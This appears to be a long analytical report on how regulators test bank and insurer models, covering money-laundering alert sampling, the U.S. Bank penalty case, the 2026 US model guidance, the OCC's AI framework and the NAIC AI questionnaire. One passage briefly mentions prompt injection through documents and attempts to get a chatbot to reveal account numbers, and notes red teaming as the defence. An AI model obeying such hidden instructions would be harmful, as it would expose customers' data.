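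Much of the guide concerns choices that can lower an estimate in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a bank has to consider whether the years used to calculate its average default rate are representative. In another of the ECB's hypothetical examples, the average is 1.6% for 2005 to 2017 but 0.8% for 2013 to 2017, a period that excludes the financial crisis. A bank that used the shorter period would halve its estimate while still meeting the legal minimum of five years of data.

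Machine learning would make some of the inspectors' questions harder to answer. During the review, banks had to justify the variables in their models and any use of human judgment. A bank may struggle to do this for the kind of opaque AI model that worried the OCC. But inspectors could compare its estimates with later defaults as well as they can for a simple model, since they need only the two sets of figures.

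## Money-laundering detection models

A bank that searches its payments for money laundering has almost nothing to check its results against. If its software misses a launderer, usually neither the bank nor the examiner who has to judge whether the software works finds out. By contrast, researchers could check German banks' default estimates because they could see whether each borrower defaulted within a year.

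### How transaction monitoring works

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a US bank must file a suspicious activity report on any transaction of at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect that the money is criminal, that the customer is evading reporting rules, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose. The reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which runs a database that investigators can search. Financial firms filed a record 4.1 million reports in 2025, about 2.19 million of them from banks, savings associations and credit unions, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

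Staff at a large bank can't review every payment, so software screens them first. It applies rules or a statistical model to account activity and produces an alert when the activity crosses a threshold. For example, a rule might flag a customer who makes several cash deposits just under $10,000 in one week, because banks must report cash transactions above that amount. An investigator then closes the alert or passes it on for closer review, which may lead to a suspicious activity report. A lower threshold catches more crime but also flags more innocent customers, and the bank has to pay people to review all the alerts.

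Banks often can't back-test money-laundering detection models as they would a loan model because nobody can say for certain how much suspicious activity took place, as the OCC noted in its 2021 booklet. A filed report records only that the bank was suspicious, so it can't confirm whether laundering occurred.

The booklet describes two substitutes. "Above-the-line" evaluation looks at the alerts the model produced, and "below-the-line" evaluation samples the activity it did not flag.

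### Alert productivity

The usual above-the-line measure is alert productivity, such as the share of alerts that lead to a suspicious activity report. It is easy to calculate because the bank already has both numbers. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, surveyed 19 of its member banks for *Getting to Effectiveness*. Those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 reports, or roughly one for every 25 alerts.

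A bank can improve this figure while missing more crime. Suppose a bank's software flags 10,000 transactions in a month and leaves 1,000,000 unflagged. Of these, 2,000 are truly suspicious, though the bank cannot know this. The bank then raises the threshold for flagging transactions.

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Alerts that lead to a report | 500 | 320 |
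| Alert productivity | 5% | 8% |
| Suspicious transactions missed (unknown to the bank) | 1,500 | 1,680 |

Productivity has risen by more than half and investigators have 6,000 fewer alerts to read, but the bank has missed 180 more suspicious transactions. An examiner who sees only the productivity figure would probably consider this an improvement.

The bank could also raise productivity without changing the model. Its own investigators decide which alerts deserve a report, so if they start reporting borderline cases to be safe, the model appears more accurate.

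### Sampling below the threshold

Below-the-line sampling at least examines unflagged transactions, which include any suspicious ones the model missed. Suppose the same bank, before changing its threshold, picks 500 of the 1,000,000 unflagged transactions at random, and its investigators find nothing suspicious. If a share *p* of the unflagged transactions were suspicious, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.6% of the unflagged transactions are suspicious.

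But 0.6% of a million is 6,000 transactions, and the bank reported only 500. The clean sample is therefore consistent with a system that catches anywhere from 8% to all of the suspicious transactions. The OCC's test was whether the rate of missed cases is within the bank's own risk tolerance, so a bank that had set its tolerance at 1% would pass.

A random sample this small is also bad at detecting change. If 1,500 of the million transactions were suspicious, the bank would get a clean sample about 47% of the time. After it raises the threshold, it would still get one 43% of the time. To lower the upper bound to 100 missed cases, investigators would have to review about 30,000 transactions and find nothing suspicious, which would take eight people roughly a year at half an hour per transaction.

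Sampling just below the threshold is much more efficient. The 6,000 transactions that the bank stopped flagging include 180 suspicious ones, or 3%, so a sample of 500 from this group would contain about 15. That would be good evidence that the new threshold is too high, but the bank couldn't use the sample to estimate how much crime it misses overall, because transactions far below the threshold may be quite different.

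Both kinds of sample depend on investigators recognising suspicious transactions. If they spot only half of those they review, the upper bound from the random sample doubles to about 12,000. Skilled launderers make their payments look ordinary, so reviewers may miss the same cases that the software misses.

### The 2021 interagency statement

The *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), issued in April by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, explained how the agencies' model guidance applied to these systems. The agencies accepted that testing might differ from that of other models because banks lack information about realised outcomes. They also observed that most money-laundering models put "greater emphasis on coverage over efficiency", so a bank might accept more alerts in order to catch more suspicious activity. Alert productivity mainly measures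 efficiency, so an examiner who treated a higher figure as better would have been pushing banks to favour efficiency over coverage.

The agencies described periodic testing of thresholds and independent validation as prudent, but gave no sample size or acceptable rate of missed cases. They stressed that the guidance had no legal force and was not a set of testing procedures, and they let each bank decide whether its system counted as a model. Lawyers quoted in Mondaq's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance* doubted that this made testing optional. The law requires a reasonably designed compliance program, and a regulator could easily decide that an untested monitoring system falls short.

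The agencies withdrew the statement in April 2026 when they replaced their model guidance. According to the OCC, the new definition of a model excludes rule-based processes that are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. Many simple alert rules, such as the one for cash deposits, probably no longer count as models.

### The test that U.S. Bank stopped

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts from its monitoring software to suit the size of its staff. In 2012 the bank had 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. From 2007 until April 2012, it also sampled transactions just below its alert thresholds. In November 2011, its staff calculated that half of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank ended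 the sampling instead.

*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2018) gives a wider range, with the tests regularly finding that more than 25%, and as many as 80%, of the sampled transactions needed a report. Either figure showed that the limits were wrong, without anyone knowing how much laundering the bank missed in total.

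OCC examiners had asked sensible questions. One repeatedly warned managers against basing the level of monitoring on the number of staff. In 2008 the OCC found that the bank had not validated the software, and in 2010 it found that the validator was not independent because he was responsible for the system. The system's manager then wrote a validation twice a year and asked a colleague to sign that he had read it, assuring the colleague that he was not "validating anything". The manager said a proper outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and the colleague's signature would do until a regulator forced the bank to pay for one.

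The bank also hid the caps. One employee kept references to limited resources out of a meeting's minutes, which were written with examiners in mind and would have misled any examiner who read them. The bank would have found it harder to evade a request for the latest below-threshold results, because there were none after April 2012 and it would have had to explain why.

When U.S. Bank later re-examined several periods of about six months, it generated 24,179 new alerts and filed 2,121 late reports on more than $700 million of transactions. Its parent company agreed to a $528 million penalty, with another $70 million for FinCEN's case. The case shows that a firm's own test can produce a clear answer even when the full truth is unknown, and that the firm may then stop running the test. It is an extreme example and doesn't indicate how many banks cap their alerts.

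### Whether examinations rewarded useful reports

Banks have long complained that examiners care more about procedure than about catching criminals. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, Baer told senators that bank examiners, rather than law enforcement, grade large banks' performance, and that they look at what they can see, such as policies, procedures and the number of alerts and reports. Court made the same complaint to a House subcommittee eight years later in *Testimony of John Court* (2026). He described a bank that law enforcement had praised for high-impact work while examiners criticised its documentation of the same activity.

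Court is general counsel of the Bank Policy Institute, whose members would save money if examiners asked for less. He didn't name the bank, so nobody can check whether the missing documents mattered. But he also points out a problem that doesn't depend on the anecdote. Examiners are not allowed to know how investigators use a report, so they can judge it only as a piece of writing. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* describes the resulting standard of quality as clear prose, a narrative that covers who, what, why and where, and sensibly ticked boxes.

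Official audits partly support the complaint that examiners focus on details. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that examiners cited about 23% of banks for Bank Secrecy Act violations each year from 2015 to 2018. Only a small percentage of the violations involved weaknesses in a bank's overall compliance program, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). The other violations were not necessarily minor, since they could include failing to report a serious crime.

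It is easier to establish that investigators use the reports than to establish which ones help. The main figures seem to conflict:

| Source | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Policy Institute, 2017 data | Investigators followed up a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports | Covers only members that recorded inquiries |
| GAO, 2015–2018 | More than 72% of surveyed federal personnel used Bank Secrecy Act reports | Includes reports on large cash transactions |
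| IRS, fiscal 2025 | Nearly 80% of criminal investigations had a main subject with a suspicious activity report | The report may not have helped the case |

The first figure is a share of reports and the third is a share of investigations, so both can be right. Most reports could lead nowhere even if most financial criminals have one on file. The 4% is too low as a measure of use, because an investigator can read a report in the database without ever contacting the bank. GAO found that agencies searched the database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, up 31% from 2014. The 80% is too high, because investigators may find a match after the investigation has begun. Only 11.7% of the IRS investigations began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, though that is still a substantial number of cases that might not otherwise have been opened.

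FinCEN's review of fiscal 2025 reported that 90% of surveyed partners found the data valuable, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that opposes warrantless searches of these records, replied that the survey measured opinion, not effectiveness. Cato is right on this narrow point, since people who get information free will usually say they value it. GAO pointed out in 2024 that the government still needed a consistent way to track the outcomes of its work against illicit finance.

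The banks' case is therefore plausible but not proven. Examiners could not see results, so they had little choice but to reward procedure. There is much less evidence on how many useful reports were lost because of this.

### New rules on effectiveness

US agencies are moving away from paperwork here too. In October 2025 FinCEN told banks that they need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, a change Court approves of. This will save a lot of work, but it removes a record that an examiner could use to check whether investigators were closing alerts too readily. The examiner could still review the transactions, but without knowing why the bank had thought them innocent.

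In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader change, a rule that would let banks shift resources towards higher-risk customers and away from what it calls a "check-the-box" exercise. The rule would separate establishing a compliance program from implementing it, so that supervisors look at effectiveness and not just technical compliance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). The Federal Reserve followed in July with a proposal that would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports. FinCEN's rule was still a proposal in late October, when Haque's *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or merely weaker.

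Whether examiners stop counting documents depends largely on whether anyone can measure effectiveness. FinCEN's proposal would help a little by requiring bank regulators to consult FinCEN before taking certain actions against a bank, since FinCEN knows more than examiners about how investigators use reports. The Federal Reserve's version omits this requirement, according to BDO. Without that knowledge, examiners told to stop counting documents may count alerts and reports instead, and a bank can improve those numbers just as easily.

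### Other properties without an observable answer

If reviewers find no failures in *n* random cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by *n*, whether the cases are bank transfers or a chatbot's answers. An examiner who hears that a firm "found no problems" should ask how many cases it reviewed, how it chose them, and how often its reviewers recognise a problem when they see one.

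Other properties may be easier to test, because a tester can sometimes create cases with known answers. A bank can feed invented laundering schemes into its software and count how many the software flags. The bank would learn whether the software catches those schemes, but not how common they are among real customers or how the software handles a scheme nobody has thought of. Someone testing an AI system's honesty can ask it questions whose answers they already know, and can ask far more questions than a bank could investigate cases by hand.

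Banks can test their detection software against outside evidence that other firms may lack. Police and prosecutors sometimes discover a launderer on their own, and a bank that receives a subpoena about a customer can check whether its software ever flagged the account. These cases are not a random sample, since they include only criminals who were caught, but the bank cannot choose which ones to count.

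## The 2026 US model guidance and its exclusion of generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the three US bank agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on models, and the OCC withdrew the booklet and questionnaire that its examiners had used to apply it. The new guidance contains no questionnaire and excludes generative and agentic AI. Generative AI produces text, images or code, as a customer chatbot does. Agentic AI takes actions, such as making a payment, with limited human involvement. Examiners kept asking about both. By June they were raising AI in every routine OCC and Federal Reserve examination, and by November state examiners and the OCC's examiners each had a new framework for doing so.

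### What the agencies withdrew

The OCC also dropped the 2021 statement on money-laundering models and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, so examiners lost several documents on the loan model at once. The FDIC, which had adopted the 2011 guidance only in 2017, rescinded its own versions.

In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) complained that agencies interpreted the model guidance inconsistently and asked them to clarify how it applied to AI. Six months later, the agencies excluded the newest kinds of AI from the guidance, which was perhaps not the change banks had wanted.

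The Federal Reserve and OCC, now joined by the FDIC, also narrowed the definition of a model. They added the word "complex" to the 2011 definition and removed "mathematical" from its list of theories. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and many rule-based systems. The loan model still qualifies. JPMorgan's 2012 value-at-risk model would also qualify, because it rested on statistical theory. But it ran on spreadsheets and one of its errors was a faulty division, so a bank could easily classify a similar model as simple arithmetic and leave it off its list of models.

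The 2026 guidance also defines model risk more narrowly than the 2011 guidance, which included poor business decisions and damage to a bank's reputation. Model risk now means the potential for "adverse financial consequences", which excludes harm to a customer whom the model wrongly refuses unless the refusal also costs the bank money.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if its models are unusually complex or its business goes beyond traditional community banking. The FDIC says more bluntly in its letter to banks that the guidance "generally does not apply" to banks at or below that size unless they have significant exposure to model risk.

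### What survived from 2011

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs with actual results | A core part of validation | Still a core part of validation |
| Effective challenge | Reviewers need incentive, competence and influence | Reviewers need expertise, independence and influence |
| Quality of the review | Documentation is the first measure listed | Depends on how rigorous and effective the review is |
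| Robustness | Show that the model is robust and stable, and try extreme values | Nothing on robustness, sensitivity or extreme values |
| Uncertainty | Give a range where possible and avoid "spurious precision" | No equivalent |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for an outsider to understand the model | "Adequate", to help with continuity and with tracking fixes |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Varies with the model and its use |

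The agencies kept outcomes analysis, which produces the best evidence, and stopped treating documentation as the first sign of a good review. That change alone would have been a clear improvement, but they also removed the passages on robustness, which required banks to run tests, and the advice on spurious precision, which was the most honest part of the 2011 text. Under the 2026 guidance, testing still evaluates whether a model "performs as intended", and a careful bank will take that to include unusual inputs, but an examiner who wants to know what happened at extreme values no longer has a sentence to cite.

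An addition in the 2026 guidance makes machine learning easier to validate. The 2011 guidance called for validators to review a model's theory, which is difficult when a model has thousands of parameters that nobody chose by hand. The agencies now accept that measures of interpretability, or comparisons with other models, may be more practical for some models.

They also accept that a bank may sometimes need to use a model before validation is complete, such as for an urgent business need. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people who rely on it, and consider limits on its use. This approach is realistic, but it depends on the bank keeping to those limits. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the value-at-risk model on a condition that the office never met.

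The word "should" appears only once in the 2026 guidance, in a footnote about systems it does not cover. The agencies say there that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide how it controls those systems.

### When examiners can still object

The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote says they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's letter says that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism, which probably means the same thing, since "alone" summarizes the footnote. An examiner cannot object to a bank's loan model just because the bank skipped a validation, but can object if the model's errors threaten the bank.

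The Federal Reserve had already moved this way in November 2025, when it instructed its supervisors, in published operating principles, to concentrate on material financial risks and avoid giving excessive attention to processes, procedures and documentation that pose no material risk to a bank. The OCC and FDIC then wrote a similar priority into their joint rule on findings. The OCC still expects more of large banks. Under its revised enforcement policy, it may escalate to an enforcement action against a large bank over practices that would not lead to the same response at a community bank, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*.

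The case for these changes is strongest where the same limited staff must handle both documentation and testing. A shorter list of findings can also make a serious warning stand out, which might have helped at Silicon Valley Bank.

The case against the joint rule is stronger for new technology. Examiners can often use years of default data to show that a loan model's errors are costing a bank money. An agent deployed last month has almost no record, so weak controls may be the only warning available. The joint rule lets examiners act on harm they could reasonably expect, without waiting for a loss. But they would have to argue from failures elsewhere, and the bank could reply that its system is different.

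The financial test is poorly suited to false statements made to customers. If a chatbot wrongly tells 50,000 customers that a transfer is free, and the bank charges each of them $30, the customers lose $1.5 million. A bank that earns $600 million a year could refund them all with less than a day's profit. An examiner would struggle to call this material harm to the bank's finances, and would probably have to show that the chatbot's answers broke the law.

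### Rules that still reach a chatbot or agent

Several laws apply whatever technology a bank uses. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, even if an AI system made the decision. Federal law bans deceptive practices towards consumers, and a false answer about a fee could be one. California and Utah require businesses in some circumstances to tell consumers that they are interacting with AI, according to Wolters Kluwer (2026), a company that sells compliance products.

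These laws mostly concern what happened to the customer, so a well-written policy is a weak defence. Enforcement also comes late, because nobody investigates until the applicant suspects that the reasons were wrong or the customer notices the fee.

Supervisory guidance on other subjects covers part of the gap. Most banks get their generative AI from outside companies, and the agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships applies to these suppliers. The accounting firm BNN advises banks to expect questions based on existing standards for governance, information security and compliance. Its guide, *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations*, notes that the council through which US bank regulators coordinate examinations has issued no booklet on AI. BNN sells advice to banks, but this advice is sound. Stanley (2026) similarly argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license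 for inaction* that banks must still manage the risks despite the exclusion.

The model guidance can still affect an excluded system indirectly. If a language model reads applicants' letters and passes a score to a loan model, the guidance covers only the loan model. But the loan model's validators would have to assess the quality of its inputs, including that score.

The 2011 methods alone were not enough to test generative AI. A tester can double an applicant's income to see how a model's output changes, but there is no obvious way to make a comparable change to a letter. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document that an AI system reads, or type a request for customers' account numbers (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025). Finding such weaknesses requires red teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system to see what it will do.

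### The request for information

When the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC excluded generative AI, they said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In mid-May the law firm Orrick (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

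This would be the agencies' second attempt to gather information about AI from financial institutions. In March 2021 they asked institutions how they used AI, how they governed and controlled it, and what difficulties they had met (ABA Banking Journal, *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning*, 2021). Institutions answer questions like these by describing their processes. The agencies would learn more this time by asking for results, such as how often a bank's chatbot gives a wrong answer and how the bank knows.

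### How the questions came back

Examiners began asking about AI without waiting for the request. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that every routine OCC or Federal Reserve examination now included some discussion of AI. Examiners asked, in writing and in person, about its use in lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. The agencies required no particular practices and treated the talks mainly as fact-finding.

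By October the questions had become more pointed. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The last question is a good one, but a bank can easily answer yes. An examiner would learn more by asking when the bank last switched an agent off and how long it took.

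A bank that hears such a question without any published standard has to guess what a good answer looks like. The old problem was that banks knew the questionnaire and could prepare for it line by line. Large banks have the resources to prepare for a wide range of questions, but surprise questions put less pressure on them now that the penalties for weak controls have fallen.

State regulators were the first to publish a more detailed framework. In September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released one with the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), so the framework could reach many of the small banks that the federal model guidance now largely does not cover. According to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process*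 (2026), it sets more concrete expectations for how firms document their use of AI, manage its risks and protect consumers.

Politicians and regulators disagreed about the direction of AI oversight. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that in July Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favoured a lighter touch for low-risk uses of AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite of the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The two positions are compatible if the lighter treatment is limited to low-risk uses, but someone still has to decide which uses count as low-risk.

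### The OCC's November framework

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI, announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title is the US government's new term for AI under a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance excluded. It also discloses that it prepared the document with the help of AI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

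The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, even when the technology is simple. In the OCC's example, a basic rule-following agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. This is better than sorting systems by how advanced they are, because a supervisor can estimate the cost of a wrong payment without understanding a neural network.

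The framework has 16 components in six groups. For each group, the table has an invented question about an agent that pays a bank's suppliers. The last column shows the minimum evidence needed to answer it.

| OCC group | Possible question about the payments agent | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whom may it pay, and up to what amount? | Documents |
| Risk | What would a wrong payment cost, and could the bank reverse it? | Documents |
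| Control | Who approves a large payment before it leaves? | Documents |
| Oversight | Who watches the agent and has the power to stop it? | Documents |
| Resilience | How long did it take to shut the agent down in the last drill? | Firm-run test |
| Assurance | How many forbidden payments did the controls block in testing? | Firm-run test |

With little extra effort, an examiner could go further and ask the bank to have the agent attempt a payment above its limit while the examiner watches. This would show whether the software enforces the limit, such as $10,000, which the examiner can't learn from the policy alone.

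Some of the components call for this kind of evidence. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises them one by one. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time can still make one disastrous payment. For more consequential uses, a bank may test how it would detect, contain and suspend a failing system. Human oversight may mean approving each action in advance, or watching with the practical ability to intervene. A person watching thousands of payments an hour would probably not have that ability.

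None of the 16 headings concerns whether a system's output is truthful. An examiner could raise the question under testing or performance monitoring, but would have to do so unprompted.

The framework uses "may" and "could" throughout. The OCC says that it sets no expectations for banks and that they are not expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Many banks will probably do so anyway, since they typically comply closely with such guidance even though it isn't binding, as Schroeder notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). A compliance officer who knows that examiners have a list of 16 components has an obvious reason to prepare documentation for each one.

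### Singapore and Canada

Two other supervisors kept generative AI within their general approach. In 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore reviewed how selected banks managed AI, and published its observations that December. The review examined who was responsible for AI and how banks identified, listed, tested and monitored their systems and rated each one's importance. It included generative AI, which the banks were then using mostly to assist staff.

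The authority proposed guidelines for all financial institutions in November 2025 and expressly included generative AI and agents. Under the proposal, a firm would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The third factor is useful for rating a chatbot, because a bank whose staff check each draft reply relies on the system much less than one that sends replies straight to customers, even if both use the same software.

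Canada's guidance covers generative AI through its definition of a model. Guideline E-23, which the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to insurers as well as banks. It defines a model as something that processes data to generate results, and it includes AI and machine-learning methods. The US definition requires "quantitative estimates", which would describe a chatbot's answers poorly even if the US guidance didn't exclude generative AI. Under E-23, a supervisor can ask the same questions about a chatbot as about a loan model, such as whether it is in the inventory, how the bank rated its risk, who reviewed it independently, and what monitoring has found.

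The US agencies excluded generative AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". Supervisors in Singapore and Canada responded to the same technology with broad principles that should go out of date slowly, but a bank can meet many of them by producing documents. Neither supervisor says how often a chatbot may be wrong, and a bank could rate, list and review its systems as required without measuring how often they are wrong.

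### Private checklists

Companies and trade bodies soon offered US banks the detail that the agencies had removed. Compliance Alliance, which is owned by state bankers' associations, lists a self-assessment for AI systems and two risk assessments for AI programs on its page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It last updated them between 22 and 24 April, within a week of the new guidance. The consultancy DSE offers a free tool for sorting AI models into risk tiers, the *Model Risk Tiering Calculator for AI Models (SR 26-2)*. SR 26-2 is the Federal Reserve's number for the guidance. The guidance does not cover chatbots, so a bank that used the calculator for one would be applying the guidance outside its scope.

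The largest of these lists is a framework for managing AI risk in financial services, which the Treasury issued in February as one of six planned resources (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*). It contains 230 control objectives, according to *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Roundup*, about twice the number of questions on the form that the OCC withdrew two months later. A bank that adopted all of them would have more items to check than before, though it could choose those that suit its systems.

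There is little public evidence of how many banks use these tools or whether examiners accept the results. The sellers also gain if banks feel exposed. CIMCON, a vendor, tells banks that ordinary model monitoring misses the ways language models and agents fail. Its checklist starts with a complete inventory that documents each system's owner, purpose and review date.

But CIMCON's next item covers honesty and robustness better than the official texts do. It tells banks to attack their own systems with manipulative prompts and to monitor them for confident but made-up answers. A bank can follow this advice without trusting the vendor. It can write 200 questions about its own fees and accounts, put them to the chatbot, and count the wrong answers.

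## The insurance regulators' AI questionnaire

When the US bank agencies excluded generative AI from their model guidance in April 2026, state insurance regulators had already begun to question insurers about it. US insurers answer mainly to state regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC drafts model documents, and each state decides whether to use them. Its AI questionnaire, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, reached its fifth draft in August 2026. The regulators edited it in public, so outsiders can see which questions they removed and, in many cases, who objected to them.

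### The 2023 bulletin

The questionnaire builds on a model bulletin about AI that the NAIC adopted in December 2023. Under the bulletin, an insurer must comply with insurance law, including the laws against unfair trade practices and unfair claims handling, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Regulators expect the insurer to keep a written program for using AI responsibly, called an AIS (AI systems) program, that covers governance, risk management, internal controls and outside suppliers. Controls should be stronger where an AI system could do consumers more harm. The bulletin also refers insurers to the NAIC's 2020 principles, which call for AI to be fair, accountable, lawful, transparent, and safe, secure and robust.

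A lawyer told regulators that 25 states had adopted the bulletin by June 2026, according to meeting minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). By then, states had moved on to putting it into practice, Hilton (2026) reported in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*.

A written program is easy for an examiner to find but hard to judge. In July 2025, the NAIC's working group on AI released a first questionnaire to help examiners judge these programs, and it wanted insurers to read the questionnaire too. Minutes from that month, in NAIC (2025), describe the tool as "simultaneously serving as a checklist for insurers". NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025) reports that in December, Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, suggested that companies outside the pilot could also use it to audit themselves. The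 insurance regulators openly hoped that companies would prepare for their questionnaire, whereas banks prepared for the OCC's because they expected an examiner to use it.

### Counting AI systems

The papers for a late-August meeting, NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), include the full text of Draft 5.0, which has four parts called exhibits. Suppose a state sends the exhibits to a home insurer that uses a model to decide which claims to refuse and a chatbot to answer policyholders' questions.

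Exhibit A is mainly a table with 13 rows for areas of the business, such as marketing, underwriting and claims. In each row the insurer enters up to eight numbers, which count the AI systems it uses, those it introduced recently, and the models that directly affect consumers or materially affect the company's finances. The insurer counts generative and agentic models separately from other machine learning, and from the generalized linear models that insurers have long used to set prices. The regulator can then decide whether the company uses enough AI to justify sending the other exhibits.

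The claims model clearly has a direct consumer impact, but the chatbot is harder to classify. Under the instructions, a model has that impact if it automates a decision about consumers or advises the person who makes one, and a chatbot that explains a policy may do neither. But the definition lists tools whose output consumers don't see as examples of what matters less, which suggests that a chatbot should count. An insurer could defend either reading. Under the narrower one, it would include the chatbot only in its total number of systems.

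Exhibit A also lists documents for the insurer to supply, the most useful of which is an inventory of models. For each model, the insurer describes the use, the effects on consumers and on its own finances, and the "inherent risk", meaning the risk before any controls. An examiner who finds the claims model rated "low" would naturally ask why. But draft 5.0 defines inherent risk as the risk of "economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting", to match the handbook for financial examiners. Giving a policyholder a wrong answer about their coverage doesn't fit easily into that definition, though the insurer should at least mention that possibility under consumer impact.

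The regulator can set a dollar threshold for what counts as material, or let the insurer use its own threshold and explain it. Suppose the home insurer's threshold is $50 million, and its claims model underpays 40,000 policyholders by $500 each. The policyholders lose $20 million in total, well below the threshold. The model still belongs in Exhibit A because it affects consumers directly. But insurers are also supposed to consider materiality when they decide which models are high-risk, so the insurer might never list this one in the exhibit that covers testing.

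### A page number as an answer

Exhibit B covers the AIS program and comes in two versions, a narrative and a checklist. In the narrative version, the insurer supplies the program and writes answers to questions, most of which begin with "Discuss".

Some of these questions are probing. For systems that affect consumers, the insurer has to explain how it finds and resolves errors and say whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. It also has to say whether the people who validate a model are independent of its developers. On testing, though, the insurer describes the "frequency, scope and methodology" of its tests, and could answer fully without reporting any results.

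The checklist version has 16 items on how the company deals with particular risks. An insurer might complete one like this (the item and headings are shortened or reworded, and the answer is invented):

| Item | "Document name and page #" | Explanation, if the program doesn't cover the item |
|---|---|---|
| 3e. Evaluates whether AI systems are suitable for their intended use | AI policy, p. 14 | – |

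The form resembles the OCC's questionnaire for banks, but an insurer can answer a question with just a page number. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a summary of the changes in draft 5.0, explains that the reference lets regulators connect a company's answers to its documents. This helps an examiner facing a 200-page policy, but the cited page will probably contain only a statement that the insurer evaluates each system before using it. The examiner would have to ask for a different document to find out whether anyone evaluated the claims model and what they concluded.

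### High-risk models and their data

Exhibit C has 15 fields for each high-risk model, and the insurer sets the criteria for "high-risk". The insurer has a reason to apply the label sparingly, since each extra high-risk model could mean another form and more questions. This incentive is weaker than German banks' incentive to underestimate their risk, because an insurer would only save some time and avoid some scrutiny.

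The inventory in Exhibit A is a partial safeguard because the regulator decides which models the insurer must describe in Exhibit C, and can pick one that the company rated as low-risk. An examiner who requests only "your high-risk models" will see only the models that the company rated as high-risk.

In Field 11, the insurer discusses how it tests the model's outputs for problems such as inaccuracy, unfair discrimination and declining performance, how it validated the model before use, and how it monitors the model now. Field 12 is "Last date of model testing". The home insurer could write that every quarter it compares the claims model's outputs with the decisions of experienced adjusters, and that the last test was on 30 June. Both answers could be true even if the model failed that test. A regulator could fix this by adding a field for the latest result and another for what the insurer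 did about it.

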